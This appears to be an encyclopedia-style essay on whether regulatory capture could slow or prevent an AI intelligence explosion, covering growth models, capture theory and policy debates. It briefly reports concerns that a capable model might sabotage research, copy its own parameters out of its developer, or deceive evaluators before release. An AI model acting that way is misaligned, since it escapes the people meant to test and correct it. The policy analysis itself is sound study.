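# Regulatory capture and the intelligence explosion: whether regulation could slow or stop AI that improves itself

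## What an intelligence explosion and regulatory capture are

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each round of progress comes faster than the last. Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve a special interest, usually the regulated industry, in ways that harm the public. Political scientists were writing about captured regulators in the 1950s, and mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed intelligence explosions since the 1960s. People disagree about whether governments could slow or stop AI that improves itself, and about whether AI companies' influence over their regulators would make that easier or harder.

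### From Good's machine to automated research

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" with human intelligence left far behind. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper's abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

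Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In the current version of the idea, a company's research department takes the place of Good's single machine. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company trains a model that is better than its top researchers at improving AI. The company has a strong commercial incentive to hand the research over to the model, which can work around the clock and be copied. By Hastings-Woodhouse's rough estimate, training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that can train the model has enough computing power to run many copies. The copies then work on the next model.

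In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and a co-author compare the growth of human and AI research effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models increased about 2.5-fold a year, and the work that models could do with a given amount of it increased about tenfold. Together, these trends increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year.

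Such growth barely affects the total while AI contributes almost nothing. But suppose AI effort has caught up with human effort, and count each as 1. A year later, human effort is 1.04 and AI effort is 25. The total has grown about thirteenfold, from 2 to about 26, when it used to grow by a few per cent a year.

The calculation extrapolates trends that may not continue, and it measures effort, not progress. MacAskill and his co-author expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Much of the dispute is about whether AI research is one of these fields. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought a runaway process was possible but a slow ramp-up more likely, with AI gradually becoming more useful to researchers.

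There is also no agreed speed at which acceleration becomes an explosion. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A law that held the speed-up to threefold would prevent an intelligence explosion under that definition, but would only make one milder under a looser definition.

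### Who uses a new model first

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training is a long computation in which software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training on worked examples and graded tasks enables the model to answer questions, write programs or carry out a long job by itself. Training and running models use much the same stock of chips, so every developer must divide its computing power between serving customers and research compute, which is used to develop better models through training, experiments and AI agents doing research.

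The developer may later release the model through an app or a programming interface, or publish its parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months as an internal model before the public gets it. Safety testing takes up some of those months, but staff can also use the model during that time. At a frontier developer, the obvious use is to write the code for the next experiments, run them and read the results. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) on the expectation that the companies developing the most advanced future systems will use them internally first.

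A company can use an AI model to develop a better one without selling either, so a law that only required a licence to sell frontier models would not directly prevent self-improvement. A company that failed to get a licence would lose revenue, which might eventually slow its research by leaving less money for chips. But it could still lawfully run ten thousand copies of the unlicensed model to develop a successor. A law on training, or on using models for research, would apply to the company whether or not it sold anything.

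Much existing practice focuses on a model's release. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, criticises this focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). The paper argues that a test before release does not prevent internal misuse if the company has already been using the model internally. Nor does it catch a model that sabotages research or copies its own parameters outside the company before the test. The paper contrasts this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security much earlier. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," because a capable model with the wrong aims would do damage during training or internal tests. These arguments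 concern safety, but they also apply to the speed of AI development, because a rule that takes effect at release would come too late to slow most of the research if that research happens before release.

### What counts as regulation

According to Borges's *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó used "regulation" in the broad sense to mean every form of state intervention in the economy (*Regulatory Capture*, 2006). This meaning suits AI because the rules that might affect self-improvement take several legal forms, though people who argue about AI regulation often have only one instrument in mind, typically a licensing agency.

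A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority approves it. A testing requirement obliges the developer to evaluate a model, and sometimes to meet a standard, before taking the next step. Disclosure rules let the developer carry on but require it to tell a regulator or the public what it is doing. Under liability, the developer needs no prior approval but must pay if its product does harm, which may make it more careful in advance. Limits on inputs restrict the resources that research uses, chiefly chips, electricity and computing power.

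Some writers would leave liability off this list. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the old general law of fraud, contract and injury as an alternative to new AI statutes, and warns that the statutes will entrench the largest companies. So someone who opposes "AI regulation" may still want courts to hold developers responsible. State action can also speed up an industry. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists intellectual property, technical standards and public infrastructure among the legal structures that can expand markets.

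### Capture, and its two kinds

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but almost everyone who discusses the idea now uses it.

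Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek rules when it could seek money. American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it drew into refining, whereas control over who may enter the business keeps the gains with existing firms. The state can supply that control because it alone may lawfully coerce, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry.

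Later scholars needed a definition of capture, and the available ones differ a good deal. Dal Bó defines it broadly, in a passage Dickinson quotes, as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". In his narrow definition, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Neither definition fits AI well. The broad one would cover almost any successful lobbying, and the narrow one applies to monopolies, which the frontier developers are not, since they compete fiercely with one another.

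Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define regulation as captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company profits from a rule is not enough. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, apply a similar standard to AI, and add that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need the expertise. Capture does not require bribery, since officials who depend on companies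 for technical knowledge, or who expect to work for them later, can drift toward the industry's view without anyone breaking a law.

Entry-barrier capture produces rules that keep new competitors out. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once decided which American airlines could fly where. Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case closest to meeting their test, but even here they find that proof of what the airlines intended and did is hard to find.

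Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement, so that the industry is less restricted than the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss give the example of mortgage lending in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the federally chartered lenders they supervised. The agencies still regulated these lenders, but the lenders had fewer rules to follow.

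In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now the much more common kind. Yet Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI use "capture" in Stigler's sense, to mean that incumbents support stringent rules such as licensing to shut out rivals. So two people can agree that AI regulation will be captured and still expect opposite results. One might expect a licence that only three companies can obtain, while the other expects a safety law that exempts those three.

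Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest case, Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the regulation's benefit to the public still exceeds its cost plus the damage done by capture. If the benefit is smaller than that total, capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again. They suspect that strong capture is rare. A partly captured AI regulator could therefore still restrict developers a good deal, but knowing that companies influence it isn't enough to work out how much it restricts them.

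### Necessary condition or contributing cause

One claim in the dispute is that an intelligence explosion requires the absence of regulatory capture, which means that no explosion can happen while regulation of the frontier developers is captured. A single explosion under captured regulation would refute this claim.

A more modest claim is that capture would slow AI down, making an explosion less likely, *P*(*E* | *R*) < *P*(*E* | not *R*), or delaying it. An explosion that happened despite capture would not refute this claim. Wet weather affects fires in a similar way. Fires need oxygen, but wet weather only makes them less likely, and statistics showing that fires are rarer in wet summers don't show that they are impossible. Evidence that captured regulators slowed some earlier industry supports the modest claim about AI, but only partly supports the stronger claim that an explosion could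 not happen under capture.

For the stronger claim to be true, captured rules would have to restrict research inside the company as well as sales. They would have to bind every developer able to start the process, in any country, for as long as that developer remained able to. The capture would also have to restrain developers, because corrosive capture leaves them freer than they would otherwise have been. The absence of capture does not guarantee an explosion either, since a country without capture could have no AI rules at all or an incorruptible regulator that has banned automated AI research.

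Carpenter and Moss define capture by reference to the public interest, so whether a restriction counts as capture depends partly on whether slowing AI is good for the public. For example, a licensing law that established developers lobbied for might keep newcomers out and slow everyone's research. Two people could agree on everything the law does to research and still disagree about whether it is capture. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion may call it sound policy with some self-interested supporters, while someone waiting for the medicines that faster research might bring may call it capture.

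For decades this had little practical importance, because no AI system could contribute much to AI research. By 2026 outside evaluators were estimating how much AI had already sped up the work inside a frontier developer, and leaders of several such companies had publicly supported slowing down. Governments now have to make decisions about research that is already under way, much of it done with models that nobody outside the companies has used.

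## The argument that captured regulation would prevent an intelligence explosion

The claim that an intelligence explosion cannot happen under captured regulation is the conclusion of an argument with five premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The premises come from economists, forum writers and critics of AI legislation, most of whom were arguing about something else.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
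|---|---|
| 1. An intelligence explosion needs fast, sustained research at a few frontier developers. | How much AI progress depends on chips, experiments and AI labour |
| 2. Governments will regulate those developers. | The laws that governments have passed, weakened or repealed since 2023 |
| 3. Special interests will capture the regulation. | Lobbying, changes to bills, and the movement of staff between companies and agencies |
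| 4. Captured regulation slows the technology it covers. | The history of nuclear power, airlines, telephones and medicines, and studies of whether protected companies innovate less |
| 5. The slowdown reaches the research loop, everywhere that matters, for long enough. | Which rules apply to training and internal use, and how quickly developers in other countries could take over |

Someone who accepts all five would conclude that captured regulation will prevent an explosion. The stronger claim is that an explosion can therefore happen only if regulation is free of capture.

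### How much slowing would be enough

The fifth premise is hard to judge without some idea of how long "long enough" is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* offers a way to think about this by focusing on the generation time, which is the time between one model and the better model it helps to build. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

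Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Ten rounds take just under 24 months, and all the rounds after that would fit into a day. If every round also has an unavoidable three-month delay, the first ten take about 54 months, and every ten after that take at least 30. Each round is still shorter than the last, so this is still an intelligence explosion, but a much slower one. A fixed delay would therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion but leave milder kinds possible.

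### Whether governments will regulate at all

Many people who worried about AI used to assume that governments would do very little. They imagined a small team building a self-improving program almost unnoticed. In a 2011 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement".

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and argued that events had already disproved it. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, and Congress had questioned AI executives while AI's economic effects were still tiny. Barnett expected the rules to become stricter as models became more capable. He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most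 powerful models.

That forecast's end date is still years away, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers worldwide that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Governments that hold this belief may pass little regulation that anyone could capture.

There are also reasons to expect continued pressure for rules. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* reports four hypotheses from the law professor Eric Goldman about why generative AI met calls for regulation much sooner than the internet did. Three are that decades of dystopian stories had taught the public to fear AI, that the mood had turned against technology companies, and that partisans on all sides were ready to accuse new publishing tools of bias. The fourth is that large incumbents dominate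 generative AI and may want regulation to cement their position, whereas the early internet had no such incumbents. If so, the incumbents' wish to protect their position contributes both to AI regulation and to its capture.

Barnett did not expect regulation to stop AI. He worried about hasty rules that would do a lot of harm for little benefit, and gave the example of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The law banned bypassing digital locks even when the copying was lawful, and some critics say it discouraged cryptography research around the world. If they are right, a badly drafted law can slow research its drafters did not have in mind.

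### Muddling along

Some writers on internet forums about AI risk think regulation could stall AI for decades while society otherwise carries on, without a war or a dictatorship. They don't claim this will happen by default, but they call it plausible and think it deserves more weight than it gets. Their main precedent is nuclear power. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. By the forum writers' account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 about the coming gap might have guessed that a nuclear war or an economic collapse would cause it.

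The argument is a reply to the view that only a worldwide police state could hold AI back for long. Innovation in most industries happens in one or a few cities, and those clusters are hard to build. If regulation crushes a cluster, the cluster typically does not move abroad. Other countries can copy a finished technology much more easily than invent the next one. AI also has bottlenecks, since at several stages of its supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. If regulation drove money and talent out of the field, algorithms would also improve more slowly.

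People who make this argument concede that AI differs from nuclear power in ways that weaken the comparison. Researchers can do much of the work remotely, a finished model can cross a border as a file, and the economic reward for having the model may be enormous. They also concede that most technologies never meet this much resistance and that the successful pauses lasted only about fifty years. One of their own examples shows that bans can fail, since the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them.

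Recursive self-improvement further weakens the comparison with nuclear power. A company that evaded nuclear rules for a year gained about a year, because reactors don't design other reactors. But an AI developer that evaded research rules for a year might use the models it built to speed up its research the next year. The nuclear precedent is also about heavy regulation in general, so it supports the argument about capture only if captured regulators caused the slowdown.

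Captured regulation that holds back AI could also do harm. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, notes that removing the regulatory barriers to cheap nuclear power could have prevented air pollution that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Someone who accepts the forum argument's prediction may still not want it to come true.

### Bad rules on purpose

If clumsy rules can stall an industry by accident, people who fear AI might want them. From 2022 onward, some writers on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, proposed using such rules to slow AI. *The Regulatory Option* calls for a body like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, to hold back AI research. The post's premise is that work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, has failed and that human survival is close to hopeless,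 so almost anything that gives people more time is worth trying.

The author observes that most mistakes in regulation reduce output. A badly worded medicines law might ban useful research, which is a reason to draft such laws carefully. But if the output is the danger, vague wording, arbitrary powers for officials and "bizarre giveaways to special interests" all become advantages. Staff at Google DeepMind would spend time on forms about how their projects affect jobs, and OpenAI would lose a day a week to committee meetings about liability for discrimination. An AI bill with these flaws might even pass more easily, because its supporters could offer something to every lobby.

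This is the closest the debate comes to a defence of the whole argument, since capture would slow AI by design. Yet the author guessed only that, in at least 5% of possible worlds, such a bureaucracy would permanently halt progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the others, the author hoped it would delay AGI by a few years.

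Readers raised the problem of capture almost at once. One suggested that the FDA impedes progress so effectively because it protects established drug companies, and that AI companies would also capture an AI agency and use its approval as cover for dangerous work. Another replied that even automatic approval takes longer than no approval process, which is true only if research has to wait for approval. A later comment described a worse result, in which DeepMind pays for compliance and hardly slows down, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studies alignment, can no longer operate legally.

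A year after posting *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its writer admitted to having been emotional and not very careful. The writer now preferred to require that new systems be reasonably interpretable and pass safety benchmarks, and eventually to cap the computing power used in a training run. The cap would fall over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *An AI Slowdown Is Better Than a Pause* likewise argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without halting development.

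Capture threatens these later proposals more than the original one. An agency meant only to obstruct can do so even if its rules are quite badly drafted. But a cap on computing power depends on one number, and a lobbyist who gets that number doubled removes much of the cap's effect.

### A chokepoint for every lobby

The policy analyst Dean Ball fears the mechanism these forum writers hoped to use. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (Ball, 2024) works through a hypothetical case based on SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division to guard against catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The governor later vetoed the bill.

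In Ball's story, the agency opens, AI companies send in their safety certifications, and no catastrophe occurs. The staff need to show that they are useful. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs, and state schools begin to lose pupils. The teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political forces in California, want something done about this. General-purpose models will probably have beaten specialised teaching software, so the agency already supervises the models that these parents and schools use.

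The agency has no authority over education. It does have many certifications of "reasonable" assurance of safety, and experts disagree about what is reasonable. So officials review them again, send a stern letter, demand internal records and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers. None of this requires corruption. One reader replied that blocking a modest agency might lead to a worse one, because politicians would write broader rules in a panic after the first scandal.

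Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, and that a central regulator would give all of them a "legal chokepoint" at which to lobby. They could slow AI's development, hinder its spread, or limit its usefulness, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its output. Ball also expects AI companies to influence a regulator that depends on their expertise, but he thinks that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

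This version avoids a difficulty with the third and fourth premises, which is that AI companies that capture the regulator may well use it to loosen the rules on themselves. Teachers and lawyers, by contrast, have no reason to help frontier developers go faster. But they would be capturing another industry's regulator. That counts as capture in the broad sense but fails Carpenter and Moss's test, because the regulated industry isn't the one distorting the rules.

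The argument runs into difficulty with the research loop, in which AI models help build their successors. A teachers' union that wants AI out of the classroom gains nothing by stopping a model from writing its successor's training code. Most of the restrictions Ball imagines would reduce developers' sales and slow their research only indirectly. Ball himself writes that nobody should expect absolute control over all AI development.

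Ball does not oppose all regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour laws that cover large AI developers as companies rather than laws on particular models or uses. In his framework paper, Ball explains that such rules could cover a company's research practices and the models it uses only internally. A lobby that captured such a regulator would have much more power over self-improvement than one that captured the Frontier Model Division, though it might not use that power.

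### Denials and replies

Some critics, such as Thomas Knapp of the Garrison Center, reject this conclusion. His *Regulatory Capture Won't Stop the Singularity* appeared in May 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prepared to recommend AI licensing to the US Senate. Knapp argued that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humanity, would come whatever governments did, because some regimes would openly ignore any global framework and others would secretly evade it. He argued that regulation would only protect companies such as OpenAI from competition, because the experts involved would be coming from industry jobs or moving to them.

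Knapp accepts that regulation will be captured but denies that this will stop the singularity. He thinks the singularity is inevitable because our ancestors have been improving their tools for at least 3.3 million years. But a trend that long is compatible with a fifty-year delay, which would matter a great deal to anyone alive now. Knapp also can't treat captured regulation as powerless, because if it keeps newcomers out, it changes who does AI research and how hard they have to compete. That might speed up research or slow it down. His point about evasion is stronger, because a single capable developer beyond the reach of the rules could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

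Another objection is that a fast takeoff would outpace rule-making. Regulators can keep up while AI improves gradually and people still do the important parts of the research. Once AI systems do all of the research, the argument goes, change will come too quickly for any legislature. If total research effort grew thirteenfold in a year, as in MacAskill and his co-author's calculation, a law that took two years to pass would be written for conditions that no longer existed.

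One reply is to write the rules before the takeoff begins, so that regulators don't have to keep up with it. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid overregulation for now while they gather information and build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. But rules written early may target the wrong things. Ball points out that many legal thresholds were set before reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. Updating the rules quickly would require current information, most of which the companies hold, so faster updates could make capture easier.

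In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) concedes more to the argument than Knapp does. He thinks government control would probably slow AI overall, but objects that it would slow the wrong kinds. He argues that governments neglect harms to foreigners or future generations, compete with one another for military power, and protect small, well-organised groups. They restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects them to restrain commercial AI while pressing on with military AI and larger models of their own.

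He also doesn't think that careful advocates can prevent this. In the 1970s, American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, an unusually powerful law, and its procedures now delay wind and solar farms while oil and gas have exemptions. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells several short stories about how AI rules might backfire, though its author doesn't expect all of them to come true.

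David Mathers replied to Tabarrok that a government can restrict private developers while funding military AI, so military funding is no reason to oppose the restrictions. He added that if companies do the basic science for commercial reasons, slowing them also slows the armed forces. Another commenter, tlevin, objected that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that advocating specific rules does harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would need to explain why AI law will turn out like the environmental act and not like the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals. Tabarrok answered that even specific advocacy spreads a fear of AI that other people can use to justify worse laws.

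In the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that supporters of regulation already knew all about capture but wanted to try anyway, because they thought the chances without regulation were worse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed, saying he had seen hardly any serious writing on how capture might increase the danger. Barnett argued that about 0.7% of people die each year, so if AI could otherwise have saved them, a one-year pause would need to reduce the risk of disaster by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo thought that a pause at the right moment would reduce it by more than ten percentage points.

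They argued about whether slowing AI is good, and both assumed it was possible. Tabarrok's point about the military could undermine the argument about capture. If a government exempts its own projects, the slowdown may not affect a developer with both the chips and the motive to start an intelligence explosion.

### Where the logic fails

Even if all five premises are true, they describe only one course of events, in which governments pass certain rules, certain interests capture those rules, and the result holds research back. They don't show that an explosion requires the absence of capture, because that claim covers every form of capture, including capture by a developer that wants its own research left alone.

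The stronger claim requires *P*(*E* | *R*) = 0, where *E* is an explosion and *R* is regulatory capture, as in the modest claim. The five premises give at most a reason to think that the kind of capture we are likely to get would block an explosion, and only if all of them hold. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all five at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That doesn't make an explosion 67% likely, because other things could prevent one.

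Regulatory capture would be one of several possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Chips might run short, or experiments might take too long. Returns might also diminish. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, progress would be barely faster than linear. Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because AI systems able to pursue complex plans may act as though they don't want it. So if no explosion ever came, we couldn't tell from that alone which obstacle had prevented it.

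The argument also requires captured rules to last, because rules that collapse after ten years would only postpone an explosion. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing down, that faster progress now makes later progress smoother. If so, chips and untried ideas could accumulate under captured rules and make the eventual acceleration sharper than the one the rules delayed.

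The argument also uses "captured" in two ways. The third premise is easy to believe if capture means only that organised interests influence the rules, but the fourth requires that their influence slows research. Entry-barrier capture and Ball's lobbies might slow it, but corrosive capture would not.

### The reverse thesis

Corrosive capture suggests the reverse of the original thesis, that an intelligence explosion may need regulatory capture to proceed unimpeded. Suppose Barnett is right that a worried public and attentive governments will produce substantial rules, and that rules made in the public interest would restrict research that could run out of control. Developers would still have strong commercial reasons to continue that research. An explosion could go ahead at full speed only if those restrictions were removed or left unenforced, and the industry would be an obvious candidate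 to bring that about.

Kokotajlo had a similar fear. He thought the policies under discussion in 2024, mostly model tests combined with safety measures, had a high risk of producing a selective pause that spared "the big corporations that most need to pause". He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He thought one advantage of a plain pause was that a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one. Because he didn't expect a pause, he demanded at a minimum that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop AGI in secret.

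The reverse thesis fails much as the original does, though, if it claims that an explosion could go unimpeded only if regulation were captured. A country might have no relevant rules, its rules might cover only products on sale, or a developer might break them undetected. A government might also remove the restrictions for its own reasons. The policymakers Abiri describes want to win a race with rival powers, and some would weaken oversight even if no company had asked. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, such a change would be capture only if the industry had intended it and helped to bring it about.

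Both theses start from the observation that AI companies will have a great deal of influence over their regulators. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the companies ask for, and they could ask for both kinds of capture at once. A law might require a licence to train any very large model, set conditions that only three companies can meet, and exempt whatever those three do with their models internally. Such a law would keep newcomers out but let the licence holders use each model to build the next.

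## What the self-improvement loop needs and where rules can reach it

A licensing law that exempted internal use would leave most of the self-improvement loop unregulated, because most of it runs inside the company. In each round, the company gathers research compute, and its human and AI researchers think of improvements and write the code to test them. They run experiments, build the ideas that work into a better model, and use that model in the next round. Selling access to the model pays for more chips. A rule could restrict any of these steps, but an outsider can observe only some of them.

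### From chips to revenue

Research compute depends on buildings and machines that take years to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. It estimates that a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new factory for the most advanced chips four to five. Each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds roughly a year to the wait. Some data centres take less time, such as xAI's Colossus, which the company built in 122 days.

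Governments can restrict chip sales, building permits and power connections. Outsiders can see data centres and count chip orders, but seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run experiments at night, so anyone enforcing a limit on research compute would need the company's records or some kind of meter inside the data centre.

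A regulator could count human researchers from a developer's payroll, but AI researchers are copies of a model running on the developer's chips, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are. A rule could limit which models may do research, or how much computing power they may use for it, but officials would need access to the company's internal logs to check compliance.

Most experiments are small training runs that test an idea before a company tries it in a large one. Legal thresholds typically apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a single model. A company could run thousands of experiments that each fall far below such a threshold, so a rule meant to limit experiments would have to apply to their combined FLOP.

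The main training run for a new model is easier to regulate because it is one large job that uses many chips for a long time. A law can require notice, tests or permission beforehand, or cap the amount of computation, measured in FLOP. But developers also improve a model through post-training, a later stage that uses worked examples and graded tasks and can take far less computing power. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a rather vague instruction.

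Developers can use a finished model in the next round of research immediately. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but also said that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help. Some proposed rules would make developers wait before using a new model this way. But outsiders cannot see such use and may not know the model exists.

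Revenue is much easier to observe. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Licences, liability and limits on products could all reduce revenue, but they would slow research only after a delay, because a developer keeps the chips it has already bought and investors may continue to fund research in the hope of later sales.

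### When research speeds itself up

Whether the loop accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones. In terms of growth rates, it is:

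growth rate of *A* = *c* · (research effort)^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the computation. The growth rate is the proportional increase in *A* per year, and the constant *c* scales it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

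When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. When AI does it, effort is proportional to *C* · *A*, where *C* is research compute, because more chips run more AI researchers and better software gets more work out of each chip. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If β is larger, each gain lowers the growth rate, and progress slows unless the developer keeps adding chips. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

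Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.25, and efficiency grows 16-fold in the first year. By the end of that year the growth rate has doubled, and by the end of the second the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real software would reach some limit first, so the equation is no longer useful by then.

Suppose a law removes 90% of the developer's research compute. Growth slows by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, at every level of efficiency. The 16-fold gain then takes a little over three years, and efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years. If the law removed 99% of the compute, efficiency would become infinite after 20 years. The cut changes *C* but not λ or β, so a fixed limit on compute delays an explosion without preventing it. To hold the growth rate steady in this example, the limit would have to halve each time efficiency quadrupled.

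### Why experiments matter

The equation assumes that λ and β never change, that software can improve indefinitely, and that every improvement is available for research as soon as someone finds it. It also omits training time, so it can't show what a compulsory delay would do. Most importantly, it treats experiments and researchers as one input, which implies that a developer short of chips for experiments could make up for the shortage with more research work.

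Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that separates experiments from labour. Each contributes a share of the research effort, and α (alpha) is labour's share. If AI supplies the labour, better software multiplies the labour but not the chips available for experiments, so the condition for acceleration becomes stricter.

| What better software multiplies | Growth rate of *A* | With fixed compute, growth accelerates if |
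|---|---|---|
| Labour and experiments | *c* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β) | λ is greater than β |
| Labour only | *c* · *C*^λ · *A*^(αλ−β) | αλ is greater than β |
| Neither, because experiments are the only constraint | *c* · *C*^λ · *A*^(−β) | never |

If labour's share is one half, αλ in the earlier example is 0.25, the same as β, so the numbers that led to infinity in two years now give steady growth. In both versions, cutting *C* slows progress by the same factor.

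Which row is right depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If tests on small models show whether an idea works, researchers can test more ideas with the same chips, and the first row applies. But researchers may be able to judge some ideas only at the scale of the newest models, and then better software saves much less computing power.

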